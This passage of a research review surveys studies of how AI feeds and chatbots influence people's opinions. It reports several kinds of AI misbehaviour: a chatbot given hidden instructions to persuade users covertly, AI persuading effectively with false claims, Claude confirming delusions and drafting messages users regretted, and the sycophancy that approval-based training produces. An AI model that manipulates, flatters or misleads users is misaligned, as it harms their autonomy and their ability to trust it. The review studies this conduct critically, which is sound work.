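People also change their minds when no AI is involved. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often they do so when choosing which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features over time, which may be a real change in how they judged, while others were just inconsistent.

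People's answers to the same question vary by chance, and this variation is easy to mistake for influence. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two of their answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. A company that asked such users the question before and after a month on its feed would find that about 18% gave a different answer the second time, even if the feed had no effect.

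An experiment with a control group solves this problem for averages, because the inconsistency affects both groups alike, but the company can't use it to identify which users the AI has changed. Limits on influence such as Kanwal and Tran's protect everyone only if they apply to each user separately, so the company would have to distinguish influence from inconsistency in one person's answers. This may be harder in the kidney allocation task than for other preferences, because few people have settled views about allocating kidneys, and their politics and hobbies are probably steadier.

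### Field experiments on feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of large early experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. In separate experiments, these researchers gave users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected users' polarisation or other political attitudes.

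An experiment on the social network X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests one explanation for why switching off Meta's algorithm had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. Switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect either, but switching it on shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched it on became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. If Meta's algorithm had already had most of its influence on users before the experiment, switching it off would not have shown an effect.

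This is a reason to record people's wishes before they join a platform, because a later record will include influence that lasts after the algorithm stops. The evidence is limited, though. The effect of switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. They were unusual, since three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default. People who choose their own settings may also respond differently to what they see.

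Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment with feeds designed to improve relations between political opponents. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their usual feeds or see one of five alternatives through a browser extension. One alternative moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and moved down insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

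Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation, the difference between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That would undo roughly two and a half years of widening in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. A 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had produced a change of 2.1 degrees on X in ten days by moving hostile posts down.

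These effects are small. Stray and colleagues had chosen ten outcomes in advance, including polarisation, and found no effect on several of the others, such as news knowledge and support for partisan violence. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might have a larger effect.

The result can also be read in two ways, because the baseline was the platforms' usual feed. The alternatives may have made people less polarised, or the usual feeds may have been keeping them more polarised than they would otherwise be. An experiment can measure the difference between two feeds, but it can't determine which of them counts as doing nothing. Constrained real-time reward depends on that choice, because the constraint forbids switching to the alternative if the usual feed is the baseline and requires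 the switch if the alternative is the baseline.

Users of the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the feed with added news and the one with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A company that judged feeds only by users' enjoyment would therefore reject those two. Adopting them would require some other standard, such as what is good for users or for society. The feed that moved outrage down reduced polarisation without a detectable loss of enjoyment, so the two standards don't always conflict. Active time changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X.

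People can change their opinions without changing their preferences. Someone who comes to think the investigations into Trump are unacceptable may want the same things from a legal system as before, but have new beliefs, true or false, about what the prosecutors did. Correcting a false belief doesn't require anyone to decide whether the person's earlier or later self should judge the change. When someone reorders their policy priorities or feels warmer towards the other party, that is closer to a change in what they value. These experiments did not measure whether a feed had given anyone a new hobby or ambition, so they provide little evidence about people like the woman who took up running.

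### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Chatbots can argue with a person directly, which ought to make them more persuasive than a feed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in something close to ordinary use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built a chatbot, paid registered voters to use it for four weeks to get them used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

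Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to argue about basic income. The subject came up in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But this doesn't fully explain why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Even among people it argued with, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. The shorter arguments may be part of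 the reason, since the sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had given the covert chatbot an opening in the previous day, its effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading that comparison as causal.

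These results weaken the worry that an AI with a long horizon will change people a little at a time, because weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was building up. But this chatbot followed a fixed instruction on one subject and did not learn from its successes. The incentive in Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to an AI that searches for whatever raises its reward. Such an AI could switch from basic income to whichever of a user's views was easiest to change.

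Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, confirm that open persuasion can be powerful. They compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than theirs. In the other experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

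When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new decision about donating. The opinion someone expresses right after a persuasive conversation is therefore a poor guide to what they will think later. This counts against objectives that use immediate ratings and supports waiting periods like the one suggested for Alice.

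The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. A developer could impose such a limit without deciding which version of a user's preferences is right, so the result favours capping influence.

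Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This supports making honesty a separate constraint, as proposed by Kanwal and Tran and by Kazeev and Phan, because users' reactions will not enforce it. It also gives some support to using informed preferences as a standard, since people might abandon an opinion based on false claims once those claims were corrected.

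### Whether users notice

Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, users of the covert version rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations. However, they sent about as many messages and trusted the chatbot about as much. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that covertly manipulated its users would risk losing some of them. If so, a company that maximised long-term engagement would have a reason to limit such manipulation, much as optimising over a long horizon discourages clickbait.

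That protection works only if noticing the influence also lowers users' opinion of the service. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that people can notice the influence without thinking less of the service. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. They chose stocks that a sensible investor could put in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in rotation, and it presented that ranking as its own judgement. The AI used the same evidence with all participants, but for half of them it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income and whether they lived alone.

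This personalisation raised the share of participants who changed their rankings from 35.0% to 59.2%, and it moved them towards the AI's ranking. It had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, including how correct, likeable and trustworthy it seemed, though a study of this size could have missed a small difference. But participants recognised the personalisation and reported that the AI had influenced them more.

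A company that watched only its ratings would have missed the change, which is a weakness in any objective that relies on ratings to warn of such changes. The result also suggests that users can know an AI is influencing them and still be swayed, so disclosure may not be enough. Connecting a stock to someone's circumstances might be good advice, and participants' values probably stayed the same while their view of which stock suited those values changed. But the AI's arguments worked even though the ranking they supported was chosen by rotation. If several options are defensible, as with Taylor's choice between cooking and teaching, whoever decides what the AI recommends gains influence over which one people choose.

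Personalisation may also affect how people use an AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those with personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. If people tell an AI more about themselves, it has more information to use in tailoring its next argument.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

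The covert chatbot depended on its subject coming up in conversation, but users raise personal matters with AI systems themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these, compared with under 1% of those on software.

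Severe cases were rare. Claude did something like confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information in 0.076% of all conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018%, or about 270. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.048% would mean 48,000 cases daily.

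Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak evidence that people's values are safe from distortion, because the method depended on users saying something revealing within a single conversation, such as that they regretted a judgement. It would never count Influenced Bob, who has no regrets.

The data also include no baseline for what users would have come to believe without Claude. In the most common pattern, users looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, Claude gave it, and they built on it. Someone who was already half convinced that the neighbours were spying on them might have become fully convinced without a chatbot, or might have mentioned it to a friend who talked them out of it.

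In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values were rated much worse, partly because many of these users had expressed regret. Ratings can therefore help detect influence that people regret, but can miss influence that convinces them. This is some of the strongest evidence from real use against judging an AI by its users' approval, and it is consistent with research on sycophancy in models trained on ratings.

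### Which influence people accept

Much of the disagreement about manipulation and paternalism would be easier to settle if people agreed on which influence they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. About 18% opposed AI that influences its users, and under 1% clearly wanted it. Some opponents wanted to make their own decisions. The rest expected the influence to be biased but disagreed about the direction, with some objecting to a Western or "eurocentric" viewpoint and others to a "woke/liberal" one.

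The figure is hard to interpret. The researchers counted requests for an unbiased AI as opposition to influence, so the figure includes people who might accept influence from a source they considered fair. On the other hand, the fact that four fifths didn't mention influence doesn't show that they accept it, because they wrote only about 40 words on whatever came to mind and nobody had asked them about it.

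Other answers suggest that many people would object to a complete ban on AI influence. Some respondents wanted an AI to encourage users in distress to seek help, or to encourage people to care about others. Respondents also often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it may do if a user asks. These answers favour proposals based on consent, such as Ashton and Franklin's, over an objective that rules out influence, but they don't support a company that wants to improve people without asking them.

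Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, so it is the most promising basis for a rule that most users would accept. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were least able to protect themselves against false claims. But respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Natural Bob and influenced Bob could therefore both ask for the truth but expect quite different feeds.
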